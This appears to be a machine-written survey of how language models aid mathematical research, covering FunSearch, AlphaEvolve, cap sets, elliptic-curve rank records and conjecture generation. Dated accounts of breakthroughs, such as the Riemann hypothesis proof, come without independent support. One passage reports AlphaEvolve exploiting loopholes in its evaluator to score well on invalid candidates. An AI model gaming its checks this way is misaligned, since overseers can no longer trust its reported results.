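# Large language models in mathematical research: pattern-based discovery and deductive reasoning

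## The claim and the background it needs

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn, from very large amounts of text, to predict the next word fragment. Mathematicians use them to look for examples, guess at new statements, search the literature and write proofs. LLMs have clearly absorbed many patterns from written mathematics. For several years, the debate over how far they could go centered on whether they could also reason, in the strict sense of getting from one statement to the next without a gap. In 2024, many specialists thought they could not.

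In December 2024, Liang, Zhang and colleagues accepted that answer in *Mathematics and Machine Creativity* but made a case for using the models anyway. They argued that current AI "may struggle with complex deductive reasoning" but has an "inherent creativity" that could support and inspire research. They say human creativity involves recognising complex patterns, abstracting concepts and forming mental models of the world, while machine creativity is "the high-throughput generation of outputs guided by relatively shallow pattern recognition". They give no test for telling a shallow pattern from a deep one, and much of the later dispute depends on what "shallow" means.

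Liang and colleagues sort the uses under three headings. One is machine-assisted proof, in which a model suggests steps of a formal proof and a proof assistant accepts or rejects each one. A formal proof is written in a language that a computer can check line by line. The most important proof assistant in what follows is Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Another use is finding patterns. Researchers compute a large table of examples, train a network to predict one quantity from the others, look at what the network relies on, and then state a formula and prove it themselves. Liang and colleagues concede that LLMs had done little of this by 2024; most of the successes came from networks that learned from tables of numbers.

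The remaining use is building explicit objects, which is where they think machine creativity shows best. They describe a project in which François Charton and colleagues trained a small network on good examples of some combinatorial object and then had it generate new ones, 100,000 of them in one problem. Many contained errors. A second stage filtered and repaired them, and the best were added to the training data. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, does something similar with an LLM that writes programs.

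The claim has two parts, and one could be true even if the other is false. The creative part is that plentiful, easily generated guesses are useful when something reliable sorts them. The deductive part is that the models cannot sort the guesses or prove results by themselves.

### What mathematicians do all day

Proving theorems is the part of mathematics that outsiders know about, but it comes fairly late in the process. Suppose someone asks whether a simple formula can produce only prime numbers (whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves). Choosing the question takes work, since most questions are either trivial or hopeless. The next step is to try examples. The formula $n^2+n+41$ gives the primes 41, 43, 47, 53, 61 and 71 for $n=0$ to $5$, and it keeps giving primes through $n=39$.

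The formula $n^2+n+41$ gives a prime for every whole number $n$ from 0 to 39. This pattern suggests the conjecture that the formula gives a prime for every whole number $n$. A conjecture is a statement that its author proposes as true but has not proved. This one is false, because at $n=40$ the value is 1681, which is $41\times 41$. A single case like this, called a counterexample, is enough to disprove a general statement.

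The leap from forty cases to "every $n$" is inductive reasoning, which goes from instances to a rule. It is how people find most conjectures, and it can fail at the next instance however long the run so far. Deductive reasoning derives a conclusion by steps each of which must follow from what came before. The same formula has a property that deduction settles completely, namely that its value is always odd. Write $n^2+n$ as $n(n+1)$. One of two neighbouring whole numbers is even, so the product is even, and adding 41 makes it odd. Nobody needs to try any cases, and there is no $n$, however large, at which this could go wrong. (Confusingly, the textbook method called "proof by induction" is deduction too.)

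No other non-constant polynomial with whole-number coefficients gives a prime at every whole number $n$ either, and the proof is short. Suppose a polynomial gives a prime $p$ at $n=a$. Increasing $n$ by $p$, $2p$, $3p$ and so on changes every power of $n$ by a multiple of $p$, so each new value of the polynomial is still a multiple of $p$. If all of these values were prime, they would all equal $p$, but a non-constant polynomial takes any one value only finitely many times, so some value is not prime. For $n^2+n+41$, which gives 41 at $n=0$, the argument shows that the value at $n=41$ is a multiple of 41, and that value is $41\times 43$.

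Some problems ask for a construction, an explicit object with a required property. A typical one, which Charton and others gave to AI systems, is to place as many points as possible on a grid so that no three of them form an isosceles triangle. Finding a large arrangement is hard, but any computer can check one by comparing the distances within each set of three points. Many counterexamples are constructions in this sense, and mass guessing is worthwhile because they are easier to check than to find.

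Proofs are harder to check than point sets, and they need more work after they are checked. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) starts from the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and repeatedly amends it. Someone must verify the solutions, because otherwise the easiest way to meet the goal is to produce wrong ones. Someone must also explain them. Other mathematicians must then digest and accept them, and finally work them into the standard theory that students learn. Tao says that of the five stages, from producing a proof to adding it to the standard theory, only the first was ever an explicit goal. He also insists that building theories matters at least as much as solving problems. The 2024 claim concerns the early part of the work, from examples to proofs.

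### How a language model writes a proof

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols. Lisa Carbone (2025), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI*, sets out the procedure for mathematicians. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to about 13,000 numbers in the large models. It then passes the vectors through many layers. In each layer it compares every token with the tokens before it, computes how relevant each of those is, and mixes their vectors together in proportion, so that the vector for "root" comes out different after "square" and after "tree". From the last token's final vector the model computes a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities:

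$$P(t \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The operator sets the temperature, $T$. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top few tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The system picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one.

Most systems choose each token by sampling, which means drawing it at random according to the model's probabilities. Small differences early on then grow into different texts, whereas a model that always picked the most probable token would give essentially the same answer to the same question each time. Suppose a model has written "To prove this, we argue by" and gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.6 and "counting" 0.2. One run in five will then attempt a counting argument. The rest of the text has to fit that choice, so a single token can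 commit a whole attempt to one method of proof.

If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred therefore has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. A person or a program still has to recognise a correct attempt among the many wrong ones. And if the model gives the decisive idea almost no probability, no practical number of attempts is likely to produce it.

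As Carbone says, an LLM is a statistical engine with no built-in machinery for formal deduction. No part of the network blocks an invalid step, and the model can write one as fluently as a valid one. She concludes that LLMs can only imitate deductive reasoning, but this doesn't follow. A valid proof is a string of tokens like any other, and nothing in the procedure stops a model from putting nearly all its probability on valid steps. Whether training achieves this is an empirical question.

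### Reasoning models

The evidence began to shift a few months before Liang and colleagues published. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. Earlier models could also do this if the user asked, but OpenAI trained o1 on its own chains by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system according to rewards. In the simplest version for mathematics, the model writes many solutions to a problem with a known answer, a program gives a reward of 1 to those that reach that answer and 0 to the rest, and training makes the choices that led to correct answers more likely. Some developers also reward individual steps. OpenAI reported that o1 learned through this training to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and drop an approach that was not working. Its accuracy rose with more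 training and with more computation per answer.

From OpenAI's figures on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard exam for US high school students, we can roughly separate the contributions of sampling and training.

| Method | GPT-4o (earlier model) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| Most common answer among 64 attempts | 13.4% | 83.3% |
| Best of 1,000 attempts, as a learned scoring program ranks them | not reported | 93% |

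Giving GPT-4o sixty-four attempts and taking a vote barely improved its score, because a vote won't select a right answer that rarely comes up. Training on chains of reasoning raised the single-attempt score eightfold. After that training, repeated attempts did improve the score, most of all when a scorer chose among the answers. The exam is weak evidence about deduction because every answer is a whole number below 1,000, and a faulty argument can still end in the correct number.

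Carbone instead describes reasoning models as hybrids that write a small computer program, run it and report the result. Many current systems can do that, and it helps with calculation, but it is a separate feature. OpenAI credited o1's gains to its training.

Liang and colleagues noted that o1 was close to perfect scores on the older school-level tests, and that its newly announced successor, o3, had reportedly solved 25% of a set of research-level problems on which most models scored under 2%. They read these figures as confirming the limits of LLMs, but in hindsight o3's result deserved more attention.

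### From December 2024 to December 2026

The deductive half of the claim described the models of its time, and it went out of date in under two years. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, treats as the tipping point. Length still seemed to be a limit in May 2026, when Castelvecchi (2026) reported, in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, that models could manage proofs of three or four pages at most. In September OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the next day the blog Computational Complexity noted, in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), that the company had written out its results in Lean. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's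 model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in mathematics. Unlike the doubters of 2024, De Toffoli and Duede object, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that a proof should give people insight and that proofs like this one give them none.

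## Searching for objects by writing and scoring programs

The creative half of the 2024 claim is strongest where a computer can score every guess. FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that Liang and colleagues mention, depends on such scoring. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used FunSearch to build objects larger than any previously known. They ran it with an off-the-shelf code-writing model, picked for speed rather than quality.

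### The loop

A person has to supply two programs. One is the evaluator, which takes a candidate object, checks that it obeys the rules of the problem and returns a score, such as its size. The other is a starting program that produces some candidate, however poor. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. It picks two programs from its store, with a preference for high scores and short code, and puts them into a prompt as version 0 and version 1, the weaker one first.
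2. The LLM writes version 2.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores what comes out. FunSearch discards any program that crashes, takes too long or produces an illegal object.
4. Any program that survives goes into the store with its score.

Two programs in the prompt work better than one, because the model can see what makes one better than the other and extend that improvement. If the stored programs became near-copies of each other, the search would soon stop producing anything new, so FunSearch keeps several separate populations ("islands"). It periodically clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a top program from a surviving island. The LLM does not change during the search. The published results took about a million samples from the LLM, typically with 15 processes calling the model and 150 processors scoring programs.

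No step depends on the model being right, because a bad program uses only a little computing time before it is discarded. The model only has to do better than random typing, which means that its changes should usually produce a program that runs and occasionally a better one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model made little use of what the prompt told it about the problem, and they treat it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with "occasionally interesting ideas".

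The store of earlier programs matters as much as the model. Suppose that a good program needs ten changes to the starting one, and that the model makes each one once in 1,000 tries. It would make all ten in a single try about once in $10^{30}$ tries. A loop that keeps every improvement and builds on it needs about 1,000 tries per change, or 10,000 in all. This is far fewer than the independent attempts in the formula $1-(1-p)^N$ would take, but it assumes that each change raises the score by itself.

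### Cap sets by hand

FunSearch became known for its work on the cap set problem. The points in this problem have $n$ coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, which are added modulo 3, so $2+1=0$. Three different points lie on a line exactly when their entries in every coordinate add up to a multiple of 3. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one.

In dimension 2 the points form a 3 by 3 grid. The lines are the three rows, the three columns and six diagonals, some of which wrap around the edges, such as (0,1), (1,2), (2,0). The largest cap set here has 4 points. A cap set has at most 2 points in each row, so one with 5 points would have 2, 2 and 1 in the three rows. Take the point that is alone in its row. The four lines through it cover the whole grid. Its row contains no other point of the set, and each of the other three lines contains at most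 one other, so the set has at most 4 points.

FunSearch does not ask the model for a cap set. A person writes a fixed program, the skeleton, that builds one greedily: it sorts all the points by a number called their priority, goes down the list, and adds each point unless it would complete a line. The model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. Suppose it gives priority 1 to points with exactly one zero and priority 0 to the rest. The skeleton then goes through the grid as follows:

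- It takes (0,1) and (0,2), whose line has (0,0) as its third point.
- It takes (1,0), which is not on that line. The pairs now rule out (0,0), (2,2) and (2,1).
- It takes (2,0), which none of the pairs rules out.
- It rejects the other five points. For instance, (1,1) would complete a line with (0,2) and (2,0).

That gives 4 points, the maximum. In a grid this small, the priorities don't affect the size. Any three points not on a line rule out three others, which leaves three of the nine free, so the greedy program always reaches 4.

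The choice of priority function starts to matter in dimension 3. The simplest function gives every point the same priority. If the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, it takes every point made only of 0s and 1s. It rejects every point that contains a 2, because changing the 2s to 0s gives one point it already has, changing them to 1s gives another, and the three points are on a line. It ends with $2^n$ points in dimension $n$, which is 8 in dimension 3. A better function gives priority 1 to the points $(a,b,c)$ for which $c$ equals $a^2+b^2$ modulo 3, and 0 to all others. Nine points have priority 1, no three of them are on a line, and 9 is the best possible.

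The skeleton also never adds a point that completes a line, so even a poor priority function produces a valid cap set, though a small one.

| Dimension | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priorities, ties in dictionary order | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Best known before FunSearch | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 496 |
| FunSearch, 2023 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 |

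In dimension 8 there are 6,561 points, too many to check every subset. The previous record, a cap set of 496 points, came from an elaborate way of combining cap sets from lower dimensions. FunSearch started from the constant function, without being given this method, and found a cap set of 512 points.

Its output was also a readable program of a few dozen lines. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the priority the program gave a point depended on whether the point had equal entries at positions that mirror each other, and they used this to write out the set by hand as four groups of 128 points. They suspect the method works because the objects mathematicians want tend to be highly structured, so a short program can describe them even when the list of points is very long.

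### AlphaEvolve and the 67 problems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, runs the same loop as FunSearch with fewer restrictions. It rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch rewrote one function of 10 to 20 lines. It needs thousands of samples rather than millions and can spend hours scoring one program. It also does better with stronger models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones. One early result, reported in the newsletter item *Google’s AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*, was a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's classic method.

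The broadest test came in November 2025, when Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*). By Quanta Magazine's count, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23 problems, matched it in 36, and fell short in 8.

Some of the 67 problems already had complete solutions, so a tie was the best possible outcome, and the 23 improvements were small. Gómez-Serrano thinks an expert could have found any one of them in a few months. The four researchers took a day or two for each, often outside their own fields. The tally is useful because they set out to report every problem they tried, if only briefly. Tao told Quanta that AI successes in general are scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures".

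For most of these problems, Georgiev and colleagues used what they call search mode, in which the LLM writes programs that search for an object instead of programs that print one. When scoring a candidate takes a thousandth of a second, an LLM call is so slow by comparison that brute force works better than calling the LLM for each candidate. In search mode, each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve the best object so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One LLM call can thus start a search through millions of candidates. Early in a run, the highest-scoring programs tend to explore widely, while later ones tend to refine objects that are already good. People don't learn much from reading a chain of such programs, but they can still study the final object.

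Many calls to a weaker model were enough for some problems but not for others. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On a fairly easy problem about functions that overlap with shifted copies of themselves, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, but it beat the published bound for a few dollars. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in the cheaper one, perhaps because its odder suggestions added variety. These results directly support the 2024 survey's point about "high-throughput generation". On a harder problem about Nikodym sets, however, the cheaper model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

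AlphaEvolve's results on the Nikodym problem also depended heavily on the user. The task is to find small sets of points in a finite grid-like space that satisfy a condition about lines. With no hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that were clearly larger than the best known. When the researchers ran it again and told it only what size was achievable, it improved at once and eventually matched that size in several different ways. They report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem wrote the prompt.

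PatternBoost, developed by Charton and colleagues, alternates between guessing and scoring as FunSearch does, but it has no LLM and evolves no programs. Instead, it retrains a small network on its own best outputs, so the network learns only from examples. FunSearch keeps its network fixed and improves a store of programs. PatternBoost can therefore pick up regularities that nobody could express in code, but it produces a list of objects without a readable method for constructing them. Georgiev and colleagues note that it disproved a conjecture that had stood for 30 years.

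In all these results, "best known" means best known at the time, and the records don't last long. By the time the 67-problem study appeared, others had already improved some of the records from AlphaEvolve's first announcement. Georgiev and colleagues expected their own records to be improved too, through better prompts, specialised methods or both. In May 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) added improved bounds for Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before some pattern has to appear in it. Another set of improved Ramsey bounds with AI help followed in October. On the mathematicians' network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) thought this a reasonable use of AI, since theory is almost no help there and computing is nearly all anyone can do, and added that the progress was "not that big".

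### Where the loop breaks

Program search needs an evaluator, which much of mathematics lacks. A program can confirm that a set of 512 points is a cap set, but no comparable check shows that 513 points are impossible, because that is a claim about every set of 513 points. In 2023 mathematicians knew the exact maximum only up to dimension 6. Program search therefore usually helps only with the part of a problem that a single object can settle. Georgiev and colleagues make the same point and add that AlphaEvolve is probably unsuitable for problems that need a deep new insight.

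Even a perfectly accurate evaluator is of little use if its score doesn't show which failed attempts are closer to success. One problem in the study asks for cylinders that all touch one another. Counting the touching pairs gives no credit for pairs that nearly touch. When the score was instead based on the distances between cylinders, it rewarded near misses, and the search became faster and more successful. If the evaluator returns only yes or no, the search can't build on partial progress and becomes a series of independent guesses. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving for this reason. A proof assistant can accept or reject a finished proof, but in 2023 it wasn't clear how to score a partial one.

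A candidate can also score well without solving the problem. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the evaluator. A typical loophole arises when a function must never be negative but the evaluator tests it only at certain points. The function $x^2-3x+2$ passes such a test at every whole number, yet it equals $-1/4$ at $x=1.5$. The model need not intend to cheat, because selection favours any invalid candidate that the evaluator accepts and scores highly, and a more extensive search is more likely to find one. An evaluator that uses exact arithmetic and checks the whole condition prevents this, but it is sometimes difficult to write. The search can also settle on trivial solutions that satisfy the rules as written but are of no interest.

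Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension than about their size in dimension 8. If $c_n$ is the largest size in dimension $n$, the growth rate is the least upper bound $C$ of all the values $c_n^{1/n}$. The set of 512 points shows only that $C$ is at least $512^{1/8}\approx 2.181$, and mathematicians already knew that $C$ is at least 2.2180. Romera-Paredes and colleagues improved this bound by instead having FunSearch look for a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. The program it produced raised the bound to 2.2184. They noticed that the program treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the recipe unchanged. They then searched only among recipes with this symmetry, which allowed much larger ones, and reached 2.2202. The best upper bound is 2.756, which leaves a large gap.

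AlphaEvolve has a setting meant to close this gap, generalizer mode, which asks for one program that works at every size and scores it on many sizes. Curiously, it generalised better when the researchers showed it good solutions for small sizes only. The best example concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a whole line in every direction. The space here has three coordinates, and the arithmetic wraps around at a prime $p$. For primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, AlphaEvolve wrote a program whose sets have

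$$\tfrac14 p^3+\tfrac78 p^2-\tfrac18$$

points. For $p=5$ that is 53 of the 125 points in the space. The scores supported the formula only at the primes that the evaluator tried. Google's reasoning model Deep Think then derived a proof for all such primes, and another Google system, AlphaProof, turned it into a formal proof in Lean. The gain on the earlier result was slight, since the two leading terms were already known. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the researchers had to check it themselves.

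People can also supply the reasoning that turns a finite structure into a statement about all inputs. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes a case where humans did this and AlphaEvolve only had to find better structures. The structures it found strengthen theorems about which optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately.

A program found by search can lead to a theorem that nobody was looking for. In October 2025 five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for a large value of a quantity defined for pairs of card shuffles. According to Quanta Magazine, it returned about 50 lines of code. One of the five, Jordan Ellenberg, realised that the program shrinks to about five lines when the number of cards is a power of 2. The group studied these lines and found that the shuffles lying between the two in the pair form a high-dimensional cube, which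 specialists had not noticed in 50 years of working with these shuffles.

### Elliptic curves and open problems in 2026

The best recent test of how far this kind of search can go is a race involving elliptic curves. These are curves with equations such as $y^2=x^3+Ax+B$, and number theorists study their rational points, the points whose coordinates are both fractions. A line through two rational points generally meets the curve in a third rational point, so repeatedly drawing lines and reflecting the results can produce many points from a few. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to reach all the rational points, not counting a finite number of exceptional starting points. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many rational points. Whether the rank can be arbitrarily large is a well-known open question.

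High-rank elliptic curves are very hard to find but easy to check. The record rank was 28 from 2006 until August 2024, when Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29. According to the Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024), they started with a family of curves that each have at least 17 independent points, which had also produced the 2006 record. A quick filter picked out the members likely to have more, and a slower search of those found 12 more on one curve.

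*Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, challenges AI systems to take the next step by finding a curve of rank at least 30. An answer consists of the five integers that define the curve, along with the $x$-coordinates of 30 points on it. The checker computes the matching $y$-coordinates, confirms that they are rational, and tests whether the points are independent. It rejects decimal approximations, which prevents one kind of cheating.

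A solution appeared on 20 August 2026, and a curve of rank at least 31 followed three days later. Both were credited to Claude, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell. The entry for *curve #302* on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard lists all 31 points, so anyone can repeat the check. Bischoff (2026), in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, reports that Alpöge and Howell used a relatively simple prompt with a version of Claude that is not public. In FunSearch, by contrast, people designed the skeleton, the store and the scoring around the model. Alpöge and Howell, however, know the subject well.

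Their record lasted less than two months. By 17 October, Elkies and Klagsbrun, now working with Samuel Li, had retaken it, as theHigherGeometer announced. The University of Zagreb's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the 32 points on their curve, whose two large coefficients have 71 and 106 digits. The record had taken 18 years to rise from 28 to 29, then took a little over two years to reach 32. Claude shares the credit for the curves of rank 30 and 31, but only the three mathematicians are credited for rank 32.

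High-rank curves are so hard to construct that Epoch AI hoped an AI that beat the record would do so with a useful new idea. The challenge is part of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) presents the collection as a "denominator" for AI mathematics, because a fixed list includes the problems AI hasn't solved as well as the solved ones that make headlines. Mathematicians on an editorial board help to grade the problems by importance, and the rank problem is in the "moderately interesting" tier. In July 2026 Epoch AI judged that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques, and that building new theory from scratch would be a significant step beyond them. Bischoff's account of the August curves describes no new idea, so they give little reason to revise that judgement. The 31 and 32 points prove that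 the ranks are at least 31 and 32, but the claim that they are no higher rests on two unproved conjectures. The question behind the race is whether ranks ever stop growing, and no list of record curves can settle it.

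## Proposing conjectures from data and examples

A record curve or cap set settles something about one object. A conjecture usually covers infinitely many cases, so a system that proposes conjectures has to get from a finite table of examples to a general statement. Most such systems go through roughly the same steps:

1. Compute examples and record several quantities for each.
2. Look for a regularity among the quantities.
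3. State it as a general claim.
4. Search for counterexamples, and revise the claim if one turns up.
5. Throw out claims that are already known or follow at once from known results.
6. Rank the rest by how much they would matter.

Five solids are enough to try this out.

| Solid | Corners $V$ | Edges $E$ | Faces $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular pyramid | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Octahedron | 6 | 12 | 8 |
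| Square pyramid | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Pentagonal prism | 10 | 15 | 7 |

Only one formula of the form $F=aV+bE+c$ fits the first three rows, namely $F=E-V+2$, and it also fits the other two. The obvious conjecture is that it holds for every solid with flat faces. A picture frame made of four bars with diamond-shaped cross-sections is a counterexample, because it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, while the formula predicts 18 faces. All the solids in the table are convex, meaning they have no dents or holes, and testing more convex solids would not have revealed the error. The conjecture is true for convex solids, but step 5 removes it because it is Euler's formula from the eighteenth century.

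### Reading a pattern off a trained network

*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) uses Euler's formula to explain a method that puts a small neural network into step 2. For each solid, the network receives $V$, $E$ and two irrelevant quantities, volume and surface area, and learns to predict $F$. If it predicts much better than chance, there is some relation to look for. The researcher then computes the rate at which the prediction changes with each input. For a network that has learned Euler's formula, these rates are $-1$ for $V$, $1$ for $E$ and $0$ for the other two. The researcher can then drop volume and surface area and look for a formula in $V$ and $E$.

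They applied this to knots, which are closed loops in space. Topologists describe a knot by invariants, numbers that stay the same however one moves the loop without cutting it. One invariant, the signature $\sigma$, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others come from the geometry of the space around the knot, and the mathematicians suspected a link between the two kinds. They computed about a dozen geometric invariants for 2.7 million knots, and a network trained on this data predicted the signature correctly 78% of the time. Three of the inputs carried nearly all the information: a real number $\lambda$ and the two parts of a complex number $\mu$, which together describe the shape of a tube around the knot. The mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, as the real part of $\lambda/\mu$ and found that the signature is roughly half of it. For example, one knot in their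 data has slope $-18.6$ and signature $-8$.

Their first conjecture was that constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ exist such that, for every knot of the type they studied,

$$|2\sigma-\text{slope}|<c_1\,\text{vol}+c_2,$$

where vol is the volume of the space around the knot. Several large datasets agreed with this, and it is false. The reason is in Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*. Take three strands of a knot that run in the same direction and give them $q$ full twists. The slope changes by about $-9q$, while $2\sigma$ changes by about $-8q$. The difference between them therefore grows with $q$, but the volume stays below a fixed limit, so no choice of constants will do. The researchers then proved a corrected inequality, in which the right-hand side is a constant times $\text{vol}/\text{inj}^3$. The injectivity radius, inj, measures how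 narrow the space around the knot gets. It is rarely small for the knots in their samples, which is why the samples gave no warning.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) argues in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* that the network did very little of the work on knots. He splits the project into eleven steps and finds that two of them used machine learning. People chose the dozen invariants, invented the slope, thought of the family of knots that might disprove the conjecture, and wrote the proof. Because the network had twelve inputs, of which three mattered, he thinks ordinary statistics would probably have been enough. He is more impressed by the other project in the 2021 work, on the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials of algebra. Its input is a graph that can have 362,880 nodes, and analysing the network led the mathematicians to a class of edges they had not expected to matter.

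Davis's point about the knots seems right, but specialists could have run that regression and had not found the relation. A quick test of whether two quantities are related is useful even when it is crude. The main limits, which Davies and colleagues acknowledge, are that the method needs many computed examples and that the pattern has to appear at sizes a computer can reach.

### Asking a language model for statements

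LLMs are trained on a great deal of theory, so they can propose conjectures without a table of data. The early attempts relied on generating many candidates. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026) reviews two of them. In 2024, Chuharski and colleagues prompted several LLMs for conjectures about a class of groups, along with code to test each one. The models produced 792 conjectures, of which about 420 were distinct, and 40 survived the tests. LeanConjecturer, from 2025, generated over 12,000 candidate statements in Lean and kept about 3,700 as valid and non-trivial. "Non-trivial" is a low bar here, since it only means that Lean's automatic tactics failed to prove the statement.

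Das's own system, HypothesiX, runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. Das asked it for a simple but non-trivial inequality about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. HypothesiX proposed a bound based on a new quantity, $B_Q(x)$. Here $Q$ is a multiple of 6 with no repeated prime factor, and the primes up to $x$ are grouped by their remainder on division by $Q$. If the smaller prime of a twin pair is in group $r$, the larger is in group $r+2$, so the number of such pairs can't exceed the size of either group. $B_Q(x)$ is the sum of the smaller of these two sizes over every $r$ for which neither $r$ nor $r+2$ shares a prime factor with $Q$. The conjecture is that the number of twin pairs up to $x$ is at most $B_Q(x)+2$, for every such $Q$ and every $x\ge 7$.

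Das tested this for $Q=30$ and $Q=210$, with $x$ up to a million, found no exception, and wrote that current methods fall short of proving it. In fact it is false, and the next natural value of $Q$ refutes it. Take $Q=2310=2\times3\times5\times7\times11$ and $x=13$:

- The primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 all divide $Q$, so the sum leaves out their groups.
- The only other prime is 13, and its possible partner groups, 11 and 15, both share a factor with $Q$.
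- So $B_Q(13)=0$, but there are three twin pairs up to 13, namely (3, 5), (5, 7) and (11, 13), and 3 is more than 2.

The number 2 in the conjecture came from the values of $Q$ in the tests, which covered a million values of $x$ but only two of $Q$. The total $B_Q$ misses exactly those pairs that contain a prime factor of $Q$. For $Q = 30$ and $Q = 210$ these are (3, 5) and (5, 7), and for $Q = 2310$ there is a third. Replacing the 2 by the number of such pairs gives a true inequality, but the argument about group sizes already proves it.

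Newer systems do more work on each candidate conjecture. In *MECA*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents develop each conjecture together with a partial argument for or against it. One agent rejects restatements of known results, direct corollaries and superficial changes of a parameter. Another sees the candidate without that argument and tries to prove or refute it. Long and colleagues then gave an automated prover five hours for each of 100 finished conjectures. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 open. They attributed 44 of the open cases to technical difficulty and 10 to defects such as a missing assumption or an ambiguous statement.

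They count the 11 refutations as a success because a statement has to be precise before anyone can refute it. That is a fair point about precision, but nearly half the conjectures were settled within five hours, even though a filter was meant to remove easy ones. The open ones are known only to be hard for one prover.

Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, built on the observation that new theorems often modify old ones, for example by weakening a hypothesis or moving to a wider setting. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, followed citations from a starting paper, recorded what changed from each theorem to the next, and then proposed a next step. A comparison group of agents had the same model and budget but no such instructions.

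In one pair of runs, the starting paper was about Wythoff Nim, a game in which players take tokens from two piles. The paper proves that if finitely many positions are relabeled as won or lost, the pattern of losing positions eventually matches the original, apart from a shift by whole numbers. Both agents tried to extend this result to a family of related games and found by computation that whole-number shifts fail there. The comparison agent went back to the original game and proposed a refinement. The other agent recorded the failure, found a 2009 paper two citations away in which fractional shifts appear, and proposed a formula that covers both results.

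LLM judges preferred the conjectures built from recorded changes in 50 comparisons and the others in 29, with 11 ties. A mathematician who didn't know which was which preferred them on 8 papers out of 12, which is weak evidence by itself. The judges also found these conjectures more significant but less plausible, by 84 votes to 39. Some such trade-off is expected, because a statement close to a known theorem is more likely to be true but less likely to be significant.

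### PatternMiner

An LLM knows theory but doesn't look at much data, while a small network sees data and knows no theory. PatternMiner, which Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *PatternMiner*, described in November, has an LLM agent do the jobs that people did in the knot project. The user supplies a broad objective and a budget, and the agent then repeats a cycle:

- It picks a prediction task related to the objective and computes examples with mathematical software.
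- It trains a small model, which may be anything from a simple decision tree to a small transformer.
- It examines the model to see what the predictions depend on, and turns this into a conjecture.
- It compares the conjecture with the literature and searches for counterexamples.
- Any counterexamples go into the next round of training.

The agent may attempt a proof at any point, and a separate adversarial review then looks for errors in it.

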